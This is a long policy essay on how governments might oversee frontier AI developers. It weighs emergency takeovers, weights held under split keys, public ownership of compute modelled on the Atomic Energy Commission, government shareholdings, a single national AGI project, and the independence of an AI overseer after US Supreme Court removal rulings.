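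*Youngstown* would protect an AI developer less than it protected the steel companies. The government held the mills for almost eight weeks before the Court ruled, and then the owners got them back. If officials seized a developer's model weights, they could keep a copy after returning them.

Even a lawful takeover could be expensive for the government. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, which usually means paying its market value. Courts have mostly rejected claims for compensation from the owners of failed banks, partly because anyone who invests in a bank knows that the government might take it over. An AI developer's investors have no such warning today, but a licensing law could provide one. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define clearly what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement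 begins.

Suppose the government took over a healthy developer worth $500 billion for 90 days. If a court thought 8% a year was a fair return, the owners could claim about $10 billion for the use of their company. If so many researchers left that the company lost 40% of its value, the owners might demand another $200 billion, but they would have to persuade the court that the takeover caused the loss and that the government must pay for it.

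New Consensus would have the government avoid such sums by paying only for physical assets at current prices and for intellectual property that has already earned money, minus the company's debts. For a developer with $40 billion of data centres and chips, $10 billion of proven software and $45 billion of debt, the government would pay $5 billion. This formula may be reasonable for a bankrupt company, but for a solvent one it would almost certainly fail in court. It would also value an unreleased model at nothing, because the model has earned no revenue, even if it were the company's most valuable asset.

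### A takeover power in the wrong hands

A government that can take over a developer to stop an executive from misusing a model can also take it over to misuse the model. This is the best reason not to copy banking law. When the FDIC takes over a bank, it gets loans it would rather sell and deposits that belong to other people, but a president who took over the leading AI developer might get the most powerful technology in the world.

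Officials' treatment of Anthropic when it refused to drop its limits on military use shows that the danger is real. The Cairo Review expects governments to become less tolerant of such refusals once a model is strategically indispensable. Existing reviews of new models use criteria that Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* suspects even the administration doesn't know. If the grounds for a takeover were as unclear, officials could take over almost any company for almost any reason.

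Narrow grounds for a takeover would help, because a judge can check whether a company refused an inspection. But an official who wanted a takeover could provoke a refusal by demanding something unreasonable, such as a copy of the model's weights by midnight. The law would need to limit what examiners can demand, and a refusal should count as grounds only after a court has upheld the demand.

The timing of the court's review matters even more, because a takeover gives the government the model, and 27 minutes is enough to copy it. The judge therefore has to rule before officials get access. The 72-hour stop order in ARI's blueprint can safely come before a ruling because it doesn't give officials access to the model. Title II requires approval in advance, but the takeover goes ahead if the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours. Under an AI law, the request should fail if the judge hasn't ruled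 by the deadline.

Title II also requires several officials to agree. This protects a company against one reckless agency, but much less against a president who can dismiss most of those officials.

Congress could also give an AI conservator far fewer powers than the FDIC has. It could forbid the conservator to copy weights onto government systems, train new models or share anything with the armed forces or intelligence agencies. It could also have a court-appointed monitor read the logs. Encryption could enforce part of this. Engineers can split the key to a stored file into three shares so that any two will open the file. If the company, the overseer and a court each held one share, neither the chief executive nor the government could unlock the model alone. But a model has to be unlocked to run, and whoever controls the machines could then copy it. Split keys would therefore work best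 for models that the takeover had shut off, which are the ones most worth protecting.

A deadline would keep government control from continuing indefinitely, as it has at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Control could end after 90 days unless Congress voted to extend it. Courts should be free to enforce that limit, so the law shouldn't include anything like section 1821(j), which restricts courts from interfering with the FDIC when it acts as a conservator or receiver.

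A smaller power might achieve most of what a takeover would. A court could order the developer and its cloud companies to freeze a model, so that nobody, including the government, could run, copy or delete it. That would stop the executive in the example almost as well, and it would give officials nothing to misuse. Either approach would fail if the executive had a hidden copy. An overseer would need to replace the managers only if they ignored the freeze or if customers depended on the frozen model. The court could choose temporary managers from outside the government.

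None of these safeguards would stop a government that was prepared to ignore the courts. Such a government wouldn't need a resolution law to send soldiers to a data centre. But a broad law would make the seizure look legitimate, so the engineers and officials who might have stopped it would find it harder to refuse to help.

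## Would public custody of model weights or computing power recreate the central bank's position?

A public custodian would control a model from the start because it would hold the weights or computing power itself, much as a central bank runs the accounts through which it sets its policy rate. It wouldn't have to seize anything in an emergency, whereas a takeover gives a government control only after something has gone wrong.

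Public custody could take several forms. A government could build the most capable models itself and forbid companies to compete. It could let companies build models but lock the weights so that nobody could run them without a public body's key. It could own the largest data centres and rent them to developers. Or it could buy or demand shares in the companies. The table compares these arrangements with a central bank's reserves.

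| | Does the custodian have a monopoly? | Can it act without the developer's help? | Can it reverse a decision? | Does it have its own information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank reserves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from official statistics and market rates |
| Single public developer | Only at home, and only if the law bans rivals | Yes, because it is the developer | It can restart a model, but can't easily recreate the companies it replaced | No, it would be reporting on itself |
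| Weights under several keys | No | Only if nobody has another usable copy | Yes | It knows when a model runs, but not what for |
| Public compute | Nearly, if it owns almost all the large data centres | Yes, on its own machines | Yes | It knows who uses the chips, but not what for |
| Government shareholding | No | No | It can sell the shares | It knows what the directors know |

Public compute comes closest to a central bank's position. Shareholding, which politicians have discussed most, is the furthest away.

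### Weights under lock and key

In an *escrow* arrangement, a third party holds something and hands it over only under agreed conditions. Businesses already use escrow for software. A hospital that depends on a small company's program may insist that the company deposit its code with an agent, who will release it if the company goes bankrupt. A similar deposit of model weights would help if an executive deleted the originals before a takeover. But it wouldn't stop the executive from using the weights, because the developer would still have a copy.

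A custodian could stop a model only if the developer's copy were unusable without the custodian's help. The developer could store the weights only in encrypted form, on chips that decrypt them internally and never output the decrypted file. If the chips also needed a new digital key every week, the custodian could stop the model within seven days by withholding the key, even if the chief executive objected. The model could run again once the custodian resumed issuing keys. The custodian would also see how many chips were sending key requests, which would give it a rough measure of internal deployment that didn't come from the company.

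The overseer's power would depend largely on how many parties had to agree. If the developer, the overseer and a court each held part of the key, and any two parts were enough, the overseer couldn't stop the model alone, because the developer and the court could unlock it together. The overseer and the court could also run the model without the developer. If the chips required all three parts, nobody could run the model without the others' agreement, but one lost part or one official's refusal could shut down a service that hospitals rely on.

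The nearest precedent is probably the American nuclear arsenal, where those who held the weapons weren't free to use them. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept almost all of the stockpile under President Truman, because of fears that the military would use it prematurely. From President Eisenhower onward, the military held nearly every weapon but still needed the president's authority to use one. In the 1960s the government began fitting weapons with coded locks, so the rule no longer depended only on officers obeying it. Civilian custody lasted less than two decades, partly because the armed forces wanted their weapons close at hand. An AI developer with millions of customers would have an equally good argument for keeping custody itself.

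Even a perfect lock wouldn't give the custodian a monopoly like the one a central bank has on issuing its currency. The developer creates the weights, so it could copy them before locking them unless the training also took place on sealed chips. Other developers can train similar models, and some publish the weights. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. If a custodian locked up the leading model in January and that gap held, anyone could download a model about as good in April.

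Three months could still give software companies useful time to repair flaws that the model had found. The gap may also be wider than it looks, because Raschka compared publicly available models, and developers often have better ones in-house.

A lock would probably do more against a dishonest executive than against criminals in general, because a criminal can wait for the downloadable version, while an executive who wants to outmanoeuvre a government or a rival needs a model the other side doesn't have. The lock would remove that advantage.

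### Owning the computers

Chips are easier to keep in public custody than weights because nobody can copy them, and some governments already own a fair number. Swiss public researchers trained a language model called Apertus on a public supercomputer, using roughly a fifteenth of the 10^26 operations at which ARI's proposed law would start to apply. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) want governments to build more models like this as an "AI Public Option". They think private companies would have to match the public model's standards to win business, but concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best private models on performance.

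A public supercomputer would let an overseer run tests and read millions of transcripts without borrowing a developer's machines. But this wouldn't amount to public custody of computing power, because the companies would still have their own data centres.

A public body would hold something like a central bank's position only if it owned nearly all the data centres big enough to train or run frontier models. Suppose a developer rents 30,000 chips from that body for a 96-day training run, and on day 40 the body discovers that dozens of employees can copy the weights without permission. It can suspend the run directly. Training software regularly saves its progress, so the run can resume later with little lost work. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the delay costs about $1.4 million a day, which is small compared with the cost of a serious theft.

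Public ownership of computing power would also cover internal deployment, because a chief executive with a secret project would have to run it on the government's chips and couldn't delete the government's record of the job. The government would still need the developer's logs and interviews with its staff to find out what the job was for. It would have to write rights to both into the rental contract and employ people to use them, much as a bank supervisor does.

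A government could get some of this control without buying the chips. Private owners could keep them, and a public body could limit how much each owner's chips may do by issuing the kind of digital licences already described. This would be far cheaper, but it relies on chips that their owners can't tamper with.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken either arrangement. Ball estimates the improvement at 400% a year. On the slightly more cautious assumption that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a quarter each year, a model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would take 7,500 next year and about 1,900 the year after. A year later it would take fewer than 500, which would fit in a modest building. A public monopoly on data centres with more than 10,000 chips would therefore control access to today's capabilities for about a year.

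The custodian's tenants would benefit from better algorithms too, so the best models would probably still come from public data centres. But a model doesn't have to be the best to be dangerous. If today's leading model could help someone make a biological weapon, so could an equally capable model three years from now, and by then the custodian might not know who was training it.

A custodian could keep lowering its threshold. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would do this for a different purpose. It covers companies whose models took at least 10^25 operations to train, and it requires the Treasury to adjust that number every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, the threshold would fall to about 1.6 × 10^23 after three years. Such a rule is easy to write into a tax law, but a custodian that followed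 it would have to own more and more ordinary computers.

### When the government owned all the nuclear fuel

The United States has tried public custody of a dangerous technology before. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the country's fissionable material, including plutonium and enriched uranium. Existing owners lost theirs and received compensation. The commission also became the only permitted owner of plants that could make enough material for a bomb. The act made it a crime for anyone else to possess the material without permission, or to export it.

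The monopoly didn't cover everything. Companies could still mine uranium and own the ore, although they usually needed a licence to transfer it. Laboratories could own small research facilities that couldn't make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. The government concentrated on the hardest step between ore and weapon, much as a compute custodian would concentrate on the largest data centres rather than laptops.

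The commission kept ownership of the material, but researchers, doctors and licensed companies could apply to use it. No applicant could receive enough to make a weapon. The commission also had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material for a purpose not stated in the application. A compute custodian could copy both rules by limiting how many chips one developer could rent and by suspending any job that didn't match its description. It would also have to watch for developers pooling their chips.

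A recall was weaker than a change in interest rates because it depended on the holder returning the material. But the commission could weigh what came back and compare it with what it had sent. A laboratory no longer had the uranium it returned, whereas a developer that returns model weights may still have a copy.

Owning the plants and everything in them also didn't free the commission from supervising them. Private companies ran the biggest ones under contract, so the commission needed inspectors to find out what the people inside were doing. The Act required these contractors to send reports, follow the commission's security rules and accept "frequent inspection".

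### Why the government gave it up

In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors under licence, but they had to lease the fuel from the government. In 1964 it ended compulsory public ownership of the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission had proposed the change in March 1963. According to Montange (1986), *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, the commission mainly feared having to pay for more and more fuel as utilities built more reactors. It also thought that utilities would invest more confidently if they owned their fuel.

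The Atomic Energy Commission's *The Atomic Energy Program*, its annual report for 1964, estimated that the new law would save the government from having $3 billion to $4 billion (perhaps $30 billion to $45 billion in today's money) tied up in reactor fuel by 1980. A compute monopoly would cost much more. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $517 billion for the compute agreements of a single developer, Anthropic, in eleven months, which is more than ten times as much.

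Companies could own nuclear fuel from August 1964, but they could keep leasing it for years. Power companies had until the end of June 1973 to buy their leased fuel or return it. President Johnson, in his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), called federal ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" but said the government would keep the control it needed. The U.S. Congress' *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) left the commission's power to regulate the material unchanged.

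So the government stopped acting as the fuel's custodian and began supervising its owners. This is decent evidence that licences and inspections can replace ownership, even for material that can destroy a city. But nuclear fuel is unusually easy to inspect because inspectors can measure it. Licensing would be less reliable for model weights, which a company can copy in half an hour.

The government also kept the most important part of its monopoly, the plants that *enrich* natural uranium so that most reactors can use it. From 1969, power companies could bring their own uranium to these plants and pay to have it enriched. Under a similar arrangement for AI, companies would own their models but still have to train them on publicly owned computers.

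That monopoly didn't last either. In the early 1970s officials expected demand for nuclear power to soar and spent billions of dollars on enrichment. In 1974 they stopped taking new orders, and foreign governments built their own plants. Demand turned out to be roughly a tenth of what officials had forecast. By 1985 the non-communist world could enrich nearly twice as much uranium as it needed, and the US government owned about three quarters of the surplus capacity. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the business, decided to write off about $4 billion of its $7.5 billion investment. Montange had advised clients in the uranium supply industry, so he wasn't neutral, but the broad story isn't in doubt.

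A public custodian of computing power could misjudge how many chips to buy. If it bought too few, it would have to turn developers away, and they would have a strong reason to go abroad. If it bought too many, taxpayers would own warehouses of ageing hardware. A central bank avoids this problem because it can create as many reserves as it likes at almost no cost.

### A share of the profits or a share of control?

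A government that can't afford all the chips could try to buy stakes in the companies that use them. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government now has a stake, beginning with 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. She sees these purchases as attempts to gain control, with no exit plan.

But owning shares doesn't always give a government control. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Lawfare, November 2026), Wu compares ways for the government to own parts of AI companies and asks which would spread the gains from AI and which would strengthen public oversight. The distinction matters because a government can have a claim on a company's profits without a say in how the company behaves, or the reverse.

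Altman's reported offer to the Trump administration is mostly about profits. According to Al Arabiya's *OpenAI discusses giving US government 5 pct stake* (2026), each leading American developer would put 5% of its shares into a special investment vehicle. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, its contribution would be worth about $43 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

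A 5% stake would give the government very little power over a developer. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders of Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. The founders could therefore outvote the government on general matters even if every other shareholder sided with it.

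Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, would require much more. Each large AI company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving the public half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The government would get half of every class of share, so founders could not keep a class with extra votes to themselves. Later share issues would come with matching shares for the public.

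A seven-member commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as the votes allowed. Its aims would include public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial soundness. Nobody could sue its chosen directors for putting these aims ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and commissioners couldn't work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

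The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the bill as giving Americans control over AI, but half the votes would mostly let the commission block decisions. It could stop a merger or refuse to re-elect a chief executive's allies, but it would need at least one other shareholder to force a change. The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies' business conduct. This sensibly guards against a cartel, but it might also prevent the commission from getting every developer to delay a dangerous kind of training at the same time.

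The commission would also have to work through the managers. A director can vote to stop a model, but somebody at the company has to switch it off. Directors mostly know only what executives tell them, and an executive who was using a model to spy on politicians wouldn't tell the board. OpenAI's board had full legal control of the company in November 2023, but it couldn't sustain its dismissal of Altman for a week.

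A *golden share* separates control from profit more neatly. It usually gives a government a veto over particular decisions, however small its stake. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. A golden share in an AI developer could require official consent before the company released its weights or moved its data centres abroad. This would work much like a licence, and the government would have to detect violations in much the same way. R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes both golden shares and minority stakes, arguing that government ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism. "Reliably" is too strong, but the government's treatment of Anthropic is a good reason to worry about cronyism.

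### An owner that profits from what it should restrain

A more serious objection to shareholding is that the government would profit from the companies it is supposed to restrain. Nathan Sanders and Schneier argue that a government with a large stake would have a reason to relax regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI whether or not it helped them. They say that the Norwegian sovereign wealth fund's large holdings in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on the companies has held back its climate policy. They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up.

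Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* similarly argues that giving up a small equity stake could win a company political cover and may be cheaper than tough regulation or a forced break-up.

The larger a government's stake in a developer, the more likely it is to affect the government's judgment. If a developer lost $2 billion by reporting a dangerous flaw, a government with 5% of the shares would bear $100 million of that loss, which is unlikely to sway it, while a government with 50% would bear $1 billion.

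Sanders's bill would give voters a personal stake in the conflict. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, partly on direct payments to Americans. If the fund were worth the $7 trillion in the press release's title, that would be $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 per person. A politician who wanted to slow AI development would have to explain to households why their payments might shrink. The fund might also press developers for dividends, because it would otherwise have to sell shares to raise cash.

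Supporters reply that public funds already own shares in private companies without ruining them. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, Avi-Yonah (2026) cites California's public pension fund and the sovereign wealth funds of Norway, Abu Dhabi and Alaska. He argues that the AI fund would be democratically accountable and subject to conflict-of-interest rules because Congress would create it by law. These are fair answers to the charge of corruption, but even an honest commissioner would know that a delay would cost the public money.

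A better reply is that governments already profit from AI through taxes. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would share the wealth by taxing data centres' energy use, and they mention a tax on tokens, the units of text that models process. Either tax would also raise more money as AI use grew. Taxation doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it at least gives the government no role in running AI companies, and an overseer whose budget doesn't depend on the revenue has little reason to care about it.

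American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that public directors would slow innovation. Slowing a dangerous model is part of an overseer's job, but a commission with five different aims could also delay a safe model for reasons unrelated to safety, and the company might struggle to tell which aim it had failed to meet.

### A single public project

The most complete form of custody would be a single government project to build frontier AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but asks how to make one less dangerous.

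She suggests that the president might be able to create such a project without formally nationalising any company. If the government used the Defense Production Act to claim nearly all large-scale compute, nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

There are good arguments for a single project. American developers would no longer have to worry that a domestic competitor would overtake them while they fixed a safety problem. The project's leaders could pause a model without asking a company, and the government could protect the weights with methods that companies don't have. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing weights.

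Critics reply that one site gives spies and saboteurs one target. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of losing their best weights in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then about 41%. A single project would be safer by this measure if its own chance was below 41%, which doesn't seem hard to achieve. But a thief who broke into the single project would get all the work of the country's best researchers, and a successful act of sabotage could stop all of that work. A foreign government that feared falling behind would also have more reason to attempt either.

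The greater danger is that the custodian becomes the insider everyone needs protection from. A central banker who misuses interest rates can cause a recession, but the rate is public and can't be used to read a journalist's messages, whereas a model can be used secretly against one person. The officials who ran a public project would have the same opportunities as a dishonest chief executive, with the police and the army on their side. They would also control most of the evidence, since an overseer would have no competing developer to compare them with.

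*Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a blog post on trade law, questions some people's hope that public ownership would at least make AI more democratic. It predicts that a small number of government experts would make complicated decisions without much transparency, and it favors detailed regulation of private companies instead. Such decision-making seems very likely in a secret project, because almost every decision would be classified.

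Several of the seven safety features Hastings-Woodhouse proposes deal with this problem. The most important is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. Internal auditors would check how the project managed its risks. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people responsible for reducing the risk weren't also measuring it.

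Other features are meant to get bad news to the top quickly. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up the compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a preset list. Urgent warnings would travel on a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An employee who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue the case without managers learning the employee's name. Both the leadership and the technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and work would resume only after the project made a positive case that it was safe.

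The project would also have one group to track rival countries' progress and plan for crises, including the theft of model weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another group would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI. The project would limit how far AI systems could take over its own research, and would increase oversight as they sped up that research.

Most of these would be good rules for a private developer too. They would also recreate supervision inside the custodian, with auditors who read the files and a board that can refuse approval. The board would have a harder job than a bank supervisor, because the custodian would belong to the same government that appointed the board. If the president could dismiss board members for refusing to approve a model, their legal authority would give them little real power.

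## Can a supervisor be as independent as a central bank?

An AI overseer needs independence from both the government and the developers. A president might tell it to go easy on a friendly company, or to punish a critic as officials tried to punish Anthropic. The developers have reasons to want a weak overseer, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology best.

A central bank faces pressure from both sides too, but it can carry out its own decisions on interest rates. A supervisor depends on the firm for information and, if the firm defies an order, on a court or a minister to enforce it. Anyone who wants to interfere with a supervisor therefore has more opportunities.

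Interference with a supervisor is also harder to see than interference with a central bank. A president who wanted lower interest rates before an election would have to win over the Fed's rate-setting committee, whose twelve voting members are seven governors and five heads of regional Reserve Banks. The president doesn't appoint the Reserve Bank heads, and one governor's 14-year term ends every two years, so a president can normally fill two of the twelve seats in four years, or a few more if governors leave early. Even if the president won over the committee, everyone could see and criticise the rate cut.

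Suppose the president wants AI examiners to overlook a problem at a company that supports the administration. One phone call to the head of the overseer might be enough. The examiners would drop a finding that would never have been published, so outsiders couldn't tell the result from a clean examination.

### Where American law draws the line

In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which extends White House control to agencies that had been largely free of it. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's "conduct of monetary policy" but covers its supervision and regulation of financial institutions (Federal Register, 2025). The same seven governors are therefore free of White House review when they set the interest rate on reserves, but not when they write rules for banks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) justifies the order on the grounds that the Constitution vests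 all executive power in the president, so everyone in the executive branch must answer to the president.

Under the order, agencies must send significant rules to the White House before publishing them. The White House budget office sets performance standards for the agencies' heads and can stop the agencies from spending money on particular activities. The president and the attorney general decide what the law means for everyone in the executive branch.

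These powers could seriously weaken an AI overseer. The budget office could forbid spending on examinations of internal deployment while still allowing it on product testing. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could decide that a risk wasn't "imminent" enough for an emergency order, and the overseer's staff would have to accept that reading.

Congress can prevent some of this, because the order applies only as far as other laws allow. Fees from banks fund the OCC, and its statute keeps those fees outside the budget office's control. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a more unusual arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Fed. An AI overseer funded by fees from developers could have similar protection.

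### Who can dismiss the supervisor?

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases that matter more than the executive order, because a new president can't revoke the rulings. The first case arose when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law let presidents remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) struck down that limit by six votes to three and overruled a precedent from 1935.

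The majority held that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", and that the president must be able to dismiss its leaders. It classed the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases in-house and sue companies as executive. An AI overseer would need at least one of these powers to stop a model. In 2024 Caputo could still cite the FTC alongside the Fed as an example of independence, though he noted that the courts were turning against such agencies.

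The other case concerned Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom the president tried to remove in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage applications, the first such attempt in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay in office during her lawsuit because she hadn't received proper notice or a chance to respond. The Court upheld the law that protects governors from dismissal without cause, relying on a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the country's founding. It didn't decide whether the president could eventually remove her.

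The accusation against Cook came from Bill Pulte, the housing regulator, whom the president can dismiss at will. An AI overseer with access to developers' logs could hold far more damaging material, and a president who controlled the overseer could ask for it. The material could be about executives, or about any politicians and journalists the executives had used models to investigate.

Congress probably can't protect an AI overseer by putting it inside the Fed. In a footnote in *Cook*, the majority said it wasn't suggesting that Congress could give the Fed "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Barrett, who dissented, asked whether all of the Fed's existing regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) treats that question as unresolved. For now, the Fed's bank supervisors have some protection because the governors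 they answer to also set interest rates.

The Court relied on history when it protected the Fed, not on the Fed's ownership of its instrument. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts might look for a founding-era precedent before they protect anyone else, and AI has none. A public custodian of computing power would probably be no safer from dismissal than a supervisor. It might argue that it only rents out its own machines and enforces nothing, but in the leading precedent, from 1926, the Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster, who also provided a public service.

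The majority in *Slaughter* had a serious argument for presidential control, which is that voters can punish a president for an agency's mistakes but can't vote out a commissioner. The majority added that agencies free of the president often come under Congress's influence instead, and members of Congress did pressure bank supervisors over property lending in 2006. But most supervision is secret, and voters can't hold a president responsible for what they can't see.

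Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but pointed out that Congress had given independent agencies vast powers to make rules and decide disputes, which presidents can now, in effect, use. He also doubted that Congress could easily take those powers back, since a president would probably veto the attempt. Congress should therefore assume, when writing any AI law, that the president will control every power the law gives the overseer.

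*Slaughter* applies only in the United States. EU law requires the European Central Bank's supervisors to act independently of governments and banks. But the EU assigned enforcement of its rules for general-purpose AI models to the European Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry.

### What Congress could still protect

The Court left room for bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. The Government Accountability Office already works this way. The president can't dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. Congress could create a similar inspectorate to read developers' logs and report to a committee in private. A court might object if the inspectorate checked whether companies were obeying the law, because that looks like enforcement.

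This inspectorate would have the information that Wills considers essential to supervision, but no authority to act on it. It would still make favouritism riskier. If it told Congress that executives had secretly copied a model, and the president's overseer then did nothing, somebody would have to explain why.

Congress can also make it harder for one party to control decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several methods, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present and supermajority votes. It warns that such rules could keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

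Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to impose, renew or lift a restriction on a developer. Every decision then needs the support of at least one opposition member. But the president could dismiss both opposition members and leave their seats empty, which would prevent the commission from deciding anything. If restrictions expire unless the commission renews them, the president could use this tactic to free a developer from them. The tactic wouldn't remove existing restrictions if they stayed in force until four members voted to lift them.

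A president can leave an agency without the quorum it needs to act, as happened to the National Labor Relations Board for most of 2025 after President Trump dismissed one of its members. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, orders lapse by default, so a president could free a developer from an order by having the Commerce Secretary let it expire. But if restrictions never lapsed, a company the president dislikes could be stuck under one, so it would need the right to ask a court to lift it.

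The Court didn't decide whether the president can dismiss lower-ranking officials and civil servants at will. If examiners keep their job protection, a director who wanted to suppress a finding would have to overrule people who could object without losing their jobs.

### The testing centre and the White House

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, has little protection of any kind. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

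In November an Associated Press story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), described the arrangement as informal reporting to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

The government's explanation is administrative. A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

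This explanation is plausible, since a small centre that tests whether models can break into computers needs to work closely with other parts of government. The centre was also never independent of the president, who can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time. But informal reporting makes it harder to find out who made a decision. If no one acted on a worrying test result, the Commerce Department and the White House could each blame the other. Outsiders are also less likely to notice that something is missing when the centre doesn't publish its research.

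Closer White House control might also reduce the information the centre gets, because the centre can test models only with the developer's agreement. A developer that has quarrelled with the administration may share less if it expects the results to go straight to the president's staff. It would find it harder to refuse an examiner with a legal right of access, but its employees might still be less candid.

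The OCC is part of the Treasury Department, but the law forbids the Treasury Secretary to intervene in a particular matter before the Comptroller, who runs the OCC. Congress could similarly bar the Commerce Secretary from interfering in the test of a particular model, and require the centre to record every White House contact about the test. After *Slaughter*, the president could still dismiss a director who refused to cooperate, but would have to do so in public.

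### Independence from the developers

Fees from developers would protect an overseer's budget from politicians, but they could make it depend on the companies instead. For example, the Office of Thrift Supervision, the savings bank regulator whose abolition Granja and Leuz studied, got between 12% and 15% of its budget from one bank, Washington Mutual, in the years before the financial crisis. Banks could switch supervisors by changing their charters, so the agency had a reason to please its largest customer. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

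An AI overseer could depend even more on each company. If four developers split a $400 million budget equally, each would pay $100 million, and the overseer would lose a quarter of its income if one moved abroad. The law could fix the total and divide it among the remaining developers, so the other three would pay about $133 million each. The overseer would then have no financial reason to keep a particular company happy. Developers also shouldn't be able to choose their overseer the way savings banks could.

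An overseer's funding problems are easier to fix than its dependence on developers' knowledge. Even with its own researchers and computers, it would need access to developers' logs, so its independence from developers would depend partly on whether courts were willing to enforce that access quickly.

### Should a supervisor be independent?

Under international banking standards, a supervisor can be as independent as a central bank. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, publishes core principles for bank supervision. Core Principle 2 calls for supervisors to be operationally independent, without interference from government or industry. The head of a supervisor should serve a minimum term, and a government should remove the head only for reasons set out in law and made public. The principle also calls for secure funding, legal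 protection for staff and accountability for how supervisors use their powers. The standards aren't legally binding, and after *Slaughter*, American agencies outside the Fed will struggle to meet the standard on removal.

Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, argues in Project Syndicate's *The Measure of Financial Regulators' Independence* that there is growing evidence for giving bank supervisors independence similar to a central bank's. He thinks the banking system is more stable when they have it. In a 2020 Bank of England working paper, Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth studied reforms in 43 countries between 1999 and 2019. They found that banks had fewer bad loans after reforms that gave supervisors more independence, and no sign that the banks became less profitable or efficient.

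This is useful evidence, but countries often reform supervision after a crisis, when they also tighten other rules and banks become more cautious anyway. The study also measured changes in the law, which may not match how freely supervisors act in practice.

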